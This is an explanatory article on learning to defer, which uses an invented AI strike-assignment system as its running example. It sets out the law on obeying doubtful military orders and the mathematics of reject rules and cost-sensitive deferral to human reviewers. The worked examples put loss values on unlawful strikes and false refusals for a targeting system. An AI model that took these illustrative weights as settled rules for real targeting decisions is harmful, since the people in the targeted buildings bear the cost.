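# Learning to defer to human operators, and when human-AI teams beat either alone

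## Doubtful orders and the option to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose, case by case, between deciding for itself and passing the case to a person, whose answer then becomes the decision. A deferral policy is the rule that determines which cases the machine keeps, which it passes on, and to whom. Such policies suit any task that a machine and a person can both do imperfectly, such as reading an X-ray. A policy that ignores how often people make mistakes will sometimes pass a case to someone more likely than the machine to get it wrong.

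Armed forces faced a version of this choice long before computers, because a soldier who receives an order that may be illegal can obey it, refuse it or ask someone. An invented order shows what the choice looks like for a machine. An AI system assigns strikes to aircraft. A commander orders it to attack a building that the target database lists as a barracks. The newest images of the building show signs of children: small figures in the yard, and child-sized clothes on a washing line. The system can comply and assign the strike. It can refuse. Or it can defer to a reviewer, the person who receives a deferred case, who would here be either a commander or a legal adviser. (A legal adviser is a military lawyer who advises commanders on the law; the American term is judge advocate.)

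The images do not show whether the order is lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, a barracks is a legitimate target, and attacking one can be lawful even if the attacker expects some civilians to die, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The images may show soldiers' children on a visit. Or the database entry may be two years old, and the soldiers may have left the building to displaced families, in which case it is no longer a military target. This is a doubtful order, meaning that the one who receives it is unsure whether it is lawful.

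### Two errors, and how to count them

Whoever judges the barracks order can make two kinds of error. A miss is judging an unlawful order to be lawful, in which case the strike goes ahead and kills families in barracks that had become a shelter. A false alarm is judging a lawful order to be unlawful. If the system acts on a false alarm, it makes a false refusal, and the soldiers in the barracks go on fighting. Military writers worry about both errors. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, an essay on the duties of American officers, Shulkitas (2026) calls a force that executes whatever it hears "a disaster waiting for a bad order". He is equally critical of a force that refuses quickly, because it would put military judgement above the elected government.

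Suppose 100 doubtful orders arrive, of which 20 are unlawful. The machine alone makes 6 misses and 9 false alarms, so it gets 85 right. A commander alone makes 10 misses and 2 false alarms, so he or she gets 88 right. Suppose instead that the machine decides some of the orders and defers the rest to the commander. Their joint accuracy is the share of all 100 orders that the two of them get right. If it is 92 per cent, the pair shows complementarity (some authors call it synergy), which means that joint accuracy is higher than either achieves alone. If it is 86 per cent, the pair is more accurate than the machine but less accurate than the commander, and the army would have done better to send the commander every order.

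Accuracy can mislead when one kind of error is worse than the other. In this example, the commander judges more accurately but also lets through more unlawful orders. A system that complied with all 100 orders would be right 80 times, but it would carry out every unlawful order in the set.

A machine usually attaches a probability to its judgement, and a deferral policy can use that number. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so that about 30 in 100 of the orders given a 30 per cent chance of being unlawful turn out to be unlawful. Calibration is useful, but it does not show that a system can distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. A system that could not tell a barracks from a shelter would still be perfectly calibrated if it gave every order in the example a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful.

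These counts depend on someone eventually learning which orders were unlawful. In the United States, a military judge decides whether an order was lawful, usually long after the event and only if a case comes to trial.

### Presumed lawful, or plainly criminal

American law presumes that a military order is lawful. The Orders Project, a group that connects service members with lawyers, collects the official texts in its handbook *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for US military trials, an order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own peril. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years' confinement, or death in time of war. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy are no defence if the order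 was otherwise lawful.

The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010), the highest US military court, repeated the three attributes that make an order lawful: it comes from someone with the authority to give it, specifically instructs someone to do or not do something, and relates to a military duty. The barracks order has all three, but none of them concerns who is inside the building.

The presumption does not apply to a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal. The recipient must refuse such an order. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives as examples orders to fire on the shipwrecked and to kill defenceless people who have already submitted. The best-known American case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the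 court held that the order Calley claimed to have followed was "palpably illegal" and that even the most ignorant person in the Army would have known it. The Manual for Courts-Martial applies the same standard to the defence of obedience to orders. An accused can rely on that defence unless they knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, cites the legal scholar Mark Osiel's description of a manifestly unlawful order as one that is criminal whatever the tactical circumstances, so the recipient can recognise it without judging the situation. The barracks order is probably not manifestly unlawful by this test, because its lawfulness depends entirely on the circumstances.

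The Law of War Manual also says that subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of legality. They may presume that an order is lawful "absent specific knowledge to the contrary". A human pilot who has seen only a set of coordinates can rely on that presumption. A machine that compares every order with fresh images is already doing the screening that the pilot may skip. The clothes on the washing line give it specific evidence that the target may be civilian, though not knowledge that it is.

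Under these rules, a soldier who wrongly refuses an order risks a criminal conviction, while one who wrongly obeys has a defence unless the illegality was known or obvious. A soldier who doubts an order therefore has good reason to comply. A designer who copied these rules into the barracks system would be accepting many misses to avoid a few false alarms. That trade may be right for an infantry company under fire, but it is less obviously right for software, which cannot be court-martialled and can look at the pictures again.

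Most service members seem to know that they must disobey unlawful orders. In a survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab, reported by Defense One (2025), four in five respondents understood this duty. Recognising an unlawful order is much harder than knowing that the duty exists.

### The middle ground

When an order is neither plainly fine nor plainly criminal, the standard instruction is to ask. Army doctrine, quoted by Maurer, directs soldiers with a complex question to seek legal counsel, or to make the best judgement they can if there is no time for that. They may also ask the person who gave the order to clarify it. *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025), a one-page sheet for service members from The Orders Project, gives more practical advice. It recommends restating the order or getting it in writing, and going to the chain of command, a military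 lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain. It also recommends keeping notes and avoiding any statement of refusal unless the order is clearly illegal.

The sheet also warns service members not to delay compliance while they seek clarification, a point that matters a great deal for machines. They should assume that they must comply at once unless told otherwise. This follows the Manual for Courts-Martial, which requires immediate compliance with any order that does not expressly or by implication allow delay. The Army's Criminal Law Deskbook, excerpted in The Orders Project handbook, is a little less strict. It accepts reasonable delay when an order sets no time for compliance, and it says that announcing an intention to disobey a future order is not yet disobedience.

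When people appear to defer, they are therefore often carrying out the order while asking about it. This works tolerably well for an order to repaint a truck, but with a strike, the answer may come after the bomb has fallen. To defer fully, the barracks system must hold the strike until the reviewer replies, so its commanders have to authorise the wait in advance. There is time for this when an order arrives at midnight for a strike at six, but very little when the order is to strike immediately.

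Advice to ask has also come from near the top of the US military. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then asked his senior legal adviser how a commander should determine whether an order is lawful. According to CNN's sources, as Raw Story relayed them, the adviser said that commanders who are unsure should consult their own legal adviser. The controversy was about what an officer should do next. A former senior defence official quoted by the Daily Beast objected that an officer has every right to call an order wrong and should not have to "quietly and silently walk away".

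One difficulty is that the adviser has no exact legal definition of an unlawful order to apply. Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate, points out that neither the Uniform Code of Military Justice (the statute that governs American service members) nor the Manual for Courts-Martial provides one. The Manual offers tests of the order's source, its military purpose and its effect on the recipient's rights. Maurer applies them to a drone operator who is ordered to kill alleged drug traffickers on a boat. The order comes down the chain of command, relates to a mission and doesn't affect the operator's own rights, so none of the tests marks it as unlawful, even though most expert commentators concluded that the American boat strikes of 2025 were illegal. The Code also doesn't punish a failure to disobey an unlawful order as such. The duty to disobey is a strong professional norm, and courts apply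 the category of "manifestly unlawful" afterwards, when someone who obeyed is on trial.

Maurer's remedy is for Congress to supply the definition. An order would be unlawful if it

- directs a crime or a breach of federal law, state law or a US treaty;
- conflicts with the legal rights of the person receiving it;
- exceeds the authority of the person giving it;
- is contrary to the Constitution; or
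- is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to a valid military purpose.

Other amendments would make it an offence to give such an order knowingly or recklessly, and would write the duty to disobey into the Code. They would also bar subordinates from inferring that an order is lawful solely from the giver's rank, the task's routine nature or their trust in the giver's judgement. Maurer chose those three influences from experience and notes that no study has tested them. A final proposal would require commanders and others in authority to take reasonable measures whenever there is "substantial uncertainty" about an order, including getting advice from a judge advocate when practicable.

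Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military justice and an editor of the handbook from The Orders Project, doubts that a definition would help. He argued in 2020 that the law is probably as clear as the unpredictability of military operations allows, and that a soldier with serious doubts should get legal advice unless the situation demands immediate action. Maurer's list would be useful where the doubt is about the law, as it was with the boats. Fidell is more persuasive about the barracks, where the doubt is mostly about who is in the building, which no statute can establish. Maurer's final proposal comes closer to resolving that doubt because it creates something like a duty to check, though it leaves open whether the strike must wait for the answer.

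The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, focuses instead on who judges the person who refused. In *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, it notes that the chain of command that issued an order also leads the prosecution of anyone who disobeys it, and it asks Congress to move such cases outside that chain. For orders that are lawful but seem to damage the constitutional system, Shulkitas proposes that the officer put the concern in writing to the commander, with a copy to an inspector general. This preserves a record for institutions that can see a wider pattern, but it would not help the people in the building, because the commander still decides whether to go ahead.

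### Australia and Germany

*Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, by Walker-Munro, applies Australian law to military AI. As under American law, members of the armed forces may presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly not, and they have a defence if they could not reasonably have known that it was unlawful. The two countries differ on ambiguous orders. An Australian who receives one must seek clarification and, if none is available, act within the law of armed conflict. In the same situation, American doctrine relies on the soldier's own best judgement, under a general rule of immediate compliance. The two approaches would give a machine quite different defaults when it asks for clarification and receives no reply.

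In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard describe German practice as requiring orders to be compatible with human dignity and of use for service, a much wider test than the American one. They expect such differences to pass into software as a kind of national bias, so two allied systems might treat the same barracks order differently. They propose that future military AI should reject a commander's order outright when a series of separate checks finds it unlawful or mistaken. Their case depends on the checks being more reliable than the commander.

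### What a legal adviser decides

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Conventions and the Protocol. According to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a briefing by the International Committee of the Red Cross, this duty is now also customary law and covers civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States accepts this article, though it rejects many other parts of the Protocol (Dinstein 2021, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*). States decide which levels of command have advisers. Armies used to post them at the headquarters of divisions or larger units, but now increasingly post them to brigades.

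Article 82 covers legal advice to commanders. It does not give a private, or a piece of software, a right to a lawyer's opinion. The ICRC is explicit that legal advisers do not replace commanders, who keep both the decision and the responsibility for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 3-46* (2018), its doctrine on legal support, likewise gives advisers a support role. Dinstein knows of one exception, Israel, where lawyers can in practice veto a commander. Everywhere else, a machine that sent the barracks order to a legal adviser would get back an opinion, which would become the decision only if the commander adopted it or had agreed beforehand to be bound by it.

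The lawyer's opinion still matters, because a commander who attacks against legal advice can expect a heavier sentence if the attack proves to be a war crime. Dinstein also considers a case almost identical to the barracks problem, in which an adviser wrongly approves an object as a lawful target. Dinstein thinks a commander who relied on that advice in good faith could not be convicted of a war crime unless the advice was manifestly wrong, but a lawyer who wrongly dismissed doubts could be charged as an accomplice. Consulting a lawyer can therefore protect the commander from conviction even when it does nothing to protect the people in the building.

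The independence of military lawyers also matters, and in the United States it is under pressure. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior Army and Air Force judge advocates in February 2025, describing them as potential "roadblocks". According to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, the process that chose their successors reduced the role of military lawyers and increased Hegseth's influence.

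The barracks system has people it could ask, and the law mostly encourages asking, but their answers may still be wrong. The commander may have issued the order based on the same stale database entry. The lawyer may have seen fewer images than the system has. Either may also accept the system's assessment when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Whether deferring helps depends on how often the reviewer would err on orders like this one, compared with the system.

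## The rule for deferring: comparing the machine's errors with the reviewer's

The simplest rule is to pass on the cases in which the machine's confidence is low. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out how to do this in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn print can make a 4 look like a 9, and a wrong reading usually does more harm than no reading, so Chow's machine could reject a character instead of giving an answer. Later researchers used the same rule to decide when a machine should hand a case to a person, and they still test newer deferral policies against it.

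### Chow's reject rule

Suppose a machine classifies orders as lawful or unlawful and gives each class a probability. If it has to answer, it makes the fewest errors by choosing the more probable class, and its chance of being wrong is one minus that class's probability. Now suppose it can reject an order instead of classifying it, with a penalty of 1 for each error and c for each rejection, where c is between 0 and 1. The average penalty for answering is the chance of being wrong, while the penalty for rejecting is always c, so the machine should reject an order whenever its highest class probability is below 1 − c. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) describes this as a threshold whose best value depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections.

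With two classes, the rejected cases form a band in the middle of the probability range. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. The probability estimate does not have to be exact, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes". If c is 0.5 or more, the band disappears, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

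Suppose the barracks system estimates a 30 per cent chance that the strike order is unlawful (this figure, like all the barracks numbers, is invented). The system is then 70 per cent sure that the order is lawful, which is below the 80 per cent threshold, so Chow's rule passes the order to the reviewer.

Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which shows that the error rate follows directly from the pattern of rejections. When the machine's probabilities are calibrated, their average is also the share of its answers that are right. An army could therefore, in principle, estimate how often its system errs without learning which orders were unlawful. That would be useful because few orders ever come before a judge, but it only works if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that when they are not, Chow's rule no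 longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better in tests on remote-sensing images.

### What happens after the machine passes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty, c, to every rejection. That makes sense if rejected cases need no further decision. But a reviewer still has to decide whether to bomb the barracks, and can be wrong too.

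*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which takes the reviewer's errors into account. Earlier methods added up the machine's losses on the cases it kept and a fixed penalty for each case it passed on. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the loss from the reviewer's answer to that case. The paper also proved that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, the two methods are identical once the penalty is adjusted to match. Chow's rule is therefore fine for a reviewer who never errs, or who is equally likely to err on every case.

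People's error rates vary from case to case, even on easy tasks. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. An annotator simulated from those labels was right about 95 per cent of the time overall, but 97.8 per cent on horses and 91 per cent on cats. Given that gap, a commander's accuracy could easily differ between a fresh target and one from an old database.

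A rule based only on the machine's confidence can pass on a hard case that the person finds even harder. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detection system that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should answer despite its low confidence. The same could be true of a commander who relied on the stale database. If the commander is right on 60 per cent of orders like this one and the machine on 70 per cent, deferring 100 of them would add ten errors.

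The other mistake is to keep a case that looks easy when the person has information the machine lacks. Suppose the new images show an empty yard and no washing line, and the machine gives a 95 per cent probability that the strike is lawful. But the legal adviser has a list of buildings in that district that the army has handed over to displaced families, and is right about 99 per cent of such orders. Chow's rule leaves all these cases to the machine, which makes about five errors in every 100 where the adviser would have made one.

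### The Bayes-optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag state the rule that avoids both mistakes. Let x be everything the machine can see about a case, Y the correct answer and M the reviewer's answer. The machine should defer when

P(M = Y | x) > the largest value of P(Y = y | x) over all possible answers y.

The left side is the chance that the reviewer is right about cases that look like this one to the machine. The right side is the chance that the machine's best answer is right. (When the two are equal, either choice gives the same accuracy.)

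For any given x there are two options, each with its own chance of error. The overall error rate is an average across cases, so choosing the option with the smaller chance of error every time gives the smallest average. Statisticians call such a rule Bayes-optimal, which here means that no other policy using the same information can make fewer errors. The machine needs to estimate how likely the reviewer's answer is to be right, but it does not need to predict the answer itself.

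The machine has no access to the adviser's list, so it can't tell which buildings are on it. It can only learn that the adviser tends to be right about buildings in that district. Mozannar and Sontag describe the hard part of the task as finding such regions without the information that makes the person better there. The machine also has to estimate the left side of the rule from past answers, which is a separate learning problem.

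Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a simple policy of this kind to find animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Like Chow's rule, it defers cases when the model's score falls within a band, but the researchers used people's past answers to choose a band in which a person is more often right than the model. Individual people had been right 96.1 per cent of the time and the model 97.2 per cent, while a perfect choice between them for each image would have reached 99.4 per cent. People were therefore worth asking about some images even though they were less accurate overall. However, the researchers also found that people's accuracy changes with what they are told about a deferral.

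The rule also applies to a whole group of deferred cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that deferring a group raises accuracy only if the reviewer's accuracy on that group exceeds the machine's. They tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The model alone was right on 92.7 per cent of days. On the 44 per cent of days that their policy deferred, it would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, so a reviewer had to be more accurate than that to help. In simulations, a reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time raised joint accuracy to 93.6 per cent, while one who was right 90 per cent of the time lowered it to 91.3 per cent, which is worse than the model alone.

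The model was no worse on the days it deferred than on the rest, because the policy was designed to reduce costs and some errors cost far more than others.

### When one error is worse than the other

The Bayes-optimal rule above counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work on deferral for this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their example is fraud in bank account applications, and in their main setting a missed fraud counts about 17 times as much as turning away an honest customer. Chow had allowed errors to count unequally in 1957, because reading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a 9.

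With unequal costs, a single accuracy figure for the reviewer is no longer enough. Alves and colleagues calculate a reviewer's expected cost from two separate rates, one for each kind of error. For orders, these are the miss rate, counted among unlawful orders only, and the false-alarm rate, counted among lawful ones. If p is the chance that an order is unlawful, the expected cost of each option is

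- comply: p × the cost of carrying out an unlawful order;
- refuse: (1 − p) × the cost of refusing a lawful order;
- defer: the cost of the delay, plus p × the miss rate × the cost of carrying out an unlawful order, plus (1 − p) × the false-alarm rate × the cost of refusing a lawful order.

The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag's framework and the later version in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) also allow an extra penalty for consulting the expert. If the machine's and the expert's errors carry the same loss and there is no penalty for consulting the expert, the comparison reduces to the Bayes-optimal rule for accuracy.

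### The barracks order in numbers

Suppose the loss is 10 for carrying out an unlawful order, 3 for refusing a lawful one, and 0.5 for holding the strike while the reviewer thinks. The machine estimates a 0.30 probability that this order is unlawful.

The expected loss is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 from complying and 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 from refusing. If the machine had nobody to ask, it should refuse, even though it estimates a 70% chance that the order is lawful.

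If a reviewer has a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the expected loss from deferring is 0.5 for the delay, 0.30 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.6 for misses and 0.70 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.21 for false alarms. The total is 1.31, which is below 2.1, so the machine should defer.

If the reviewer's miss rate is 50 per cent, the cost of possible misses rises to 1.5 and the total to 2.21. Refusing is now slightly cheaper. To find the break-even point, set the cost of deferring equal to the cost of refusing and call the miss rate m:

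0.5 + 3m + 0.21 = 2.1, so m = 1.39 / 3, or about 46 per cent.

The machine should ask a reviewer who misses fewer than 46 per cent of unlawful orders like this one. If the reviewer misses more, it should refuse the order without asking. Grimal and Pollard's proposal that military AI should reject a suspect order outright therefore makes sense for this order only if the available reviewers miss more than 46 per cent.

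The reviewer who misses half of all unlawful orders still judges 78 per cent of orders like this one correctly (half of the 30 in every 100 that are unlawful and nine-tenths of the 70 that are lawful), while the machine's best guess is correct for 70 per cent. The accuracy rule would therefore defer to the reviewer. It would keep deferring until the reviewer missed about 77 per cent of unlawful orders, because it gives no extra weight to the families in the building.

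The choice also depends on p. The table gives the expected costs for four orders and the same two reviewers, both with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Chance that the order is unlawful | Comply | Refuse | Defer (20% miss rate) | Defer (50% miss rate) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.85 | 0.89 | 1.04 | Comply |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 1.74 | Defer to either reviewer |
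| 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.31 | 2.21 | Defer to the first reviewer; refuse if only the second is available |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 1.20 | 1.82 | 3.62 | Refuse |

With the better reviewer, the machine should defer any order whose chance of being unlawful is between about 10 and 47 per cent. With the worse one, the band shrinks to between 15 and 29 per cent. If that reviewer's miss rate rises above about 68 per cent, the machine should not defer any orders to them. Chow's band is the same for every reviewer.

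The penalty for delay matters most when the machine estimates a low probability that an order is unlawful. If the estimate is 3 per cent, complying has an expected loss of 0.3. This is less than the 0.5 penalty for waiting, so even a perfect reviewer is not worth consulting.

These losses are illustrative, and changing them can reverse the answer. Suppose soldiers in the barracks are firing on a friendly unit, and the army assigns a false refusal a loss of 10 instead of 3. Refusing then has an expected loss of 7.0, while complying still has one of 3.0. Deferring to the worse reviewer has an expected loss of 2.7, so that reviewer becomes worth asking, provided the wait still adds only 0.5.

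A designer who gives more weight to unlawful killing may need to send fewer orders to a human, because deferring, unlike refusing, can still end in a strike. If carrying out an unlawful order is assigned a loss of 100, refusing the barracks order still has an expected loss of 2.1, while deferring it to the better reviewer has an expected loss of 6.71. The break-even miss rate falls from 46 per cent to under 5 per cent, so the reviewer has to miss far fewer unlawful orders to justify deferring.

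### How much the extra numbers help in practice

The calculation needs a correct probability from the machine as well as the reviewer's two error rates. If half the orders that the machine marks 0.30 are actually unlawful, refusing has an expected loss of 1.5 and deferring to the better reviewer has one of 1.65, so the machine would be wrong to defer. These numbers can be so hard to estimate correctly that a cruder rule does better.

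Yu and colleagues found this on the Columbia River. They set a penalty of 100 for missing a day of dangerous heat, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, these penalties justify deferring a prediction of "safe" if its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent, but a prediction of "dangerous" only if that chance is above 33 per cent. This is why their policy deferred so many days on which the model was probably right. They trained a separate model to estimate the chance of error from six groups of signals. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but the resulting policy incurred a penalty of 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule.

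This supports Chow's rule, but only to a limited extent. The reviewer in that comparison was simulated and never wrong, and Madras and colleagues proved that ignoring the reviewer's errors does no harm in that case. The separate model had to pick out risks of around 1 per cent after training on only 1,195 days, about 8 per cent of which were errors. A military system would face a worse version of this problem, because its most important threshold would also lie at low probabilities and it would have far fewer confirmed examples of unlawful orders than Yu and colleagues had of warm rivers.

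The river study also supports treating refusal as a separate option. Its policy compared deferring with acting on the model's more probable answer, but left out the option of acting on the less probable but safer one. When the simulated reviewer was right 70 per cent of the time, the policy's daily loss was 1.994. Taking the reviewer's accuracy into account reduced this to 1.563. But the loss was just 0.596 for a policy that never deferred and predicted danger more readily because misses were heavily penalised. The equivalent for the barracks system is to refuse an order that is probably lawful, which is the best choice by the calculation when the reviewer is poor.

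### Can lawfulness have a price?

This arithmetic gives an unlawful strike a penalty of 10 and weighs it against false refusals at 3 each. An obvious objection is that the law forbids unlawful attacks outright, and an army can't earn permission for one by carrying out four lawful attacks on time. Commanders weigh civilian deaths against military advantage as part of deciding whether an attack is lawful, but they may not trade lawfulness itself for something else.

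For manifestly unlawful orders, the objection is correct. The recipient of an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors must refuse it regardless of the expected losses, so a system should check for such orders before it calculates anything. Without that check, badly chosen losses could lead the system to comply. Suppose a designer assigned a loss of 1,000 to wrongly refusing an order and 10 to wrongly complying with one. A system that was 99 per cent sure an order was criminal would then calculate an expected loss of 10 for refusing and 9.9 for complying, and it would comply. Deferring would also be wrong, because a reviewer with a 20 per cent miss rate would let through one in five of these orders.

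The same absolute ban can't cover doubtful orders. Forbidding any risk of carrying out an unlawful order in effect treats a miss as infinitely bad. The system would then have to refuse every order with the slightest chance of being unlawful. It couldn't defer to a reviewer either, because every reviewer sometimes misses an unlawful order. No army could operate such a system, and American law, which presumes that orders are lawful, does not require soldiers to behave that way.

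Anyone who obeys some doubtful orders and refuses others has a point at which they switch, and that point implies how bad they consider one error relative to the other, even if they never put numbers on either. A soldier who obeys unless at least 90 per cent sure that an order is unlawful is acting as if refusing a lawful order were nine times as bad as obeying an unlawful one. With the weights from the barracks example, the switch comes at about 23 per cent when there is nobody to ask. Some error is unavoidable when orders are doubtful, and the threshold determines which kind happens more often.

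The objection leaves the problem of who decides how much weight each error gets. The families in the building would be the ones harmed by a miss, and they have no say in whether it counts as 10 or 100. Writing the weights down at least allows legal advisers and others to challenge them before the system is in use, which is hard to do with a threshold that exists only in a commander's head.

The first check can fail too, because a machine may mistake a manifestly unlawful order for a doubtful one. Such mistakes should be less common than errors about the barracks, since the machine does not have to work out who is inside a building. The refusal threshold also provides some protection. With the better reviewer, the barracks system refuses any order it thinks more than 47 per cent likely to be unlawful, so an order missed by the first check would reach the reviewer only if the machine also thought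 it was probably lawful.

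## How a deferral policy learns a person's error rates

To apply the Bayes-optimal rule, the barracks system must estimate from past cases how often its reviewer is right about orders like this one. Each training case consists of the machine's input, the true answer, and the person's answer. For a strike order, these would be the order with its images and database entry, whether the order was lawful, and whether the commander judged it lawful.

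Mozannar and colleagues stress that the true answer is distinct from the person's answer, even if people supply both. For a chest X-ray, the true answer might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the person's answer might be the reading of one radiologist outside that group. If a commander's own verdict were also used as the true answer, the commander would appear never to make a mistake, and the system would learn to defer every order.

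The records don't have to include everything the person knew, such as the legal adviser's list of handed-over buildings. But each training case needs a person's judgment as well as the true answer, so the data take more work to collect than those for an ordinary classifier.

### Training the machine alone, or with the reviewer in mind

The most obvious method, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, separately trains one model to classify cases, using the true answers, and another to predict whether the person will be right. For each new case, the system compares the classifier's estimated chance of being right with the person's, and defers if the person's is higher.

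The classifier in this method learns without regard to who will handle which cases, so it can end up learning to judge cases that will go to the person anyway. Suppose the classifier is so simple that it can learn only one of two rules for judging strike orders. The table gives the number of correct judgements out of 100 invented orders.

| | 60 strikes on buildings | 40 strikes on vehicles | All 100 |
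|---|---|---|---|
| Machine using rule A | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Machine using rule B | 33 | 38 | 71 |
| Commander | 57 | 24 | 81 |

A machine trained alone learns rule A, because rule A gets more orders right overall than rule B. But the commander is better than rule A on both buildings and vehicles, so the best deferral policy defers every order to them, and joint accuracy is 81 per cent. With rule B, the machine would keep the vehicle strikes and defer the building strikes, for a joint accuracy of 95 per cent (38 + 57). Joint training aims to find rule B by training the classifier and the deferral policy together on the pair's errors.

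If the machine could learn both rules, training it alone would do no harm. It would get 54 buildings and 38 vehicles right, and comparing it with the commander to decide when to defer would again give 95 per cent. Joint training therefore matters most when the model is simple or there is little data.

One drawback is that the machine with rule B is right about only 33 of the 60 building strikes, barely better than a coin toss. If the commander cannot be reached, the system has to judge those orders itself. Mozannar and colleagues address this with an optional extra training term that makes the classifier learn the deferred cases too.

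### Treating "defer" as an extra answer

Training changes a model's internal numbers in small steps meant to reduce its errors. The error count rarely shows which step to take, because a small step usually leaves every answer unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the error count.

Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. The model gives a score to each possible answer and another to "defer". A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If p is the share of the true answer and s is the share of "defer", the loss on one case is

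−log p − log s, if the person was right;

−log p, if the person was wrong.

After training, the system picks whichever option has the largest share.

Suppose the model gives an order shares of 0.5 for "lawful", 0.2 for "unlawful" and 0.3 for "defer", and the order was unlawful. If the commander misjudged the order, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61, and training can reduce it only by raising the share of "unlawful". If the commander judged it correctly, the loss also includes −log 0.3, for a total of 2.81, and training raises the shares of both "unlawful" and "defer". Over many cases, the share of "defer" grows for the kinds of orders the commander tends to judge correctly.

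Among cases that look the same to the machine, the person is right with some probability q. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the average loss is lowest when each answer's share is its true probability divided by 1 + q, and the share of "defer" is q / (1 + q). The shares all have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when q is greater than the probability of the machine's best answer, as the Bayes-optimal rule requires.

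In the barracks example, the machine gave the order a 70 per cent chance of being lawful, and the worse reviewer judged 78 per cent of such orders correctly. The ideal shares are 0.39 for "lawful", 0.17 for "unlawful" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If the reviewer were right only 60 per cent of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would comply.

A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimising it produces the policy with the fewest errors, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. The loss that Madras and colleagues used when they introduced learning to defer is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of it on small photographs, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's did not change, so deferring looked like a bad choice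 for every image.

The loss above counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for unequal penalties, in which each option's weight is the worst option's penalty for that case minus its own. In the barracks example, the penalties are 10 for carrying out an unlawful order, 3 for refusing a lawful one and 0.5 for the delay. If an order is unlawful and the reviewer judged it correctly, complying has a penalty of 10, refusing 0 and deferring 0.5, so the weights are 0, 10 and 9.5. If the reviewer judged it lawful, deferring has a penalty of 10.5, the highest of the three, so its weight is 0.

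This version is also consistent, and the designer doesn't have to estimate the miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, because the cost of each training case already reflects which error the reviewer made. But the costs are built into the trained system, so an army that decided to count a miss as 100 instead of 10 would have to retrain it.

### Probabilities above one

A system trained with this loss should also reveal how reliable it thinks the person is. Since the ideal share of "defer" is s = q / (1 + q), the implied chance that the person is right is

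q = s / (1 − s).

A probability cannot be greater than 1, so s, the share of "defer", should never be greater than 0.5. But softmax does not enforce that limit. If s is 0.6, the implied chance that the reviewer is right is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who correctly classified 75 per cent of images in five classes and 20 per cent in five others. For 39.4 per cent of the test images, the trained system's estimate of the probability that this expert was right was above 1.

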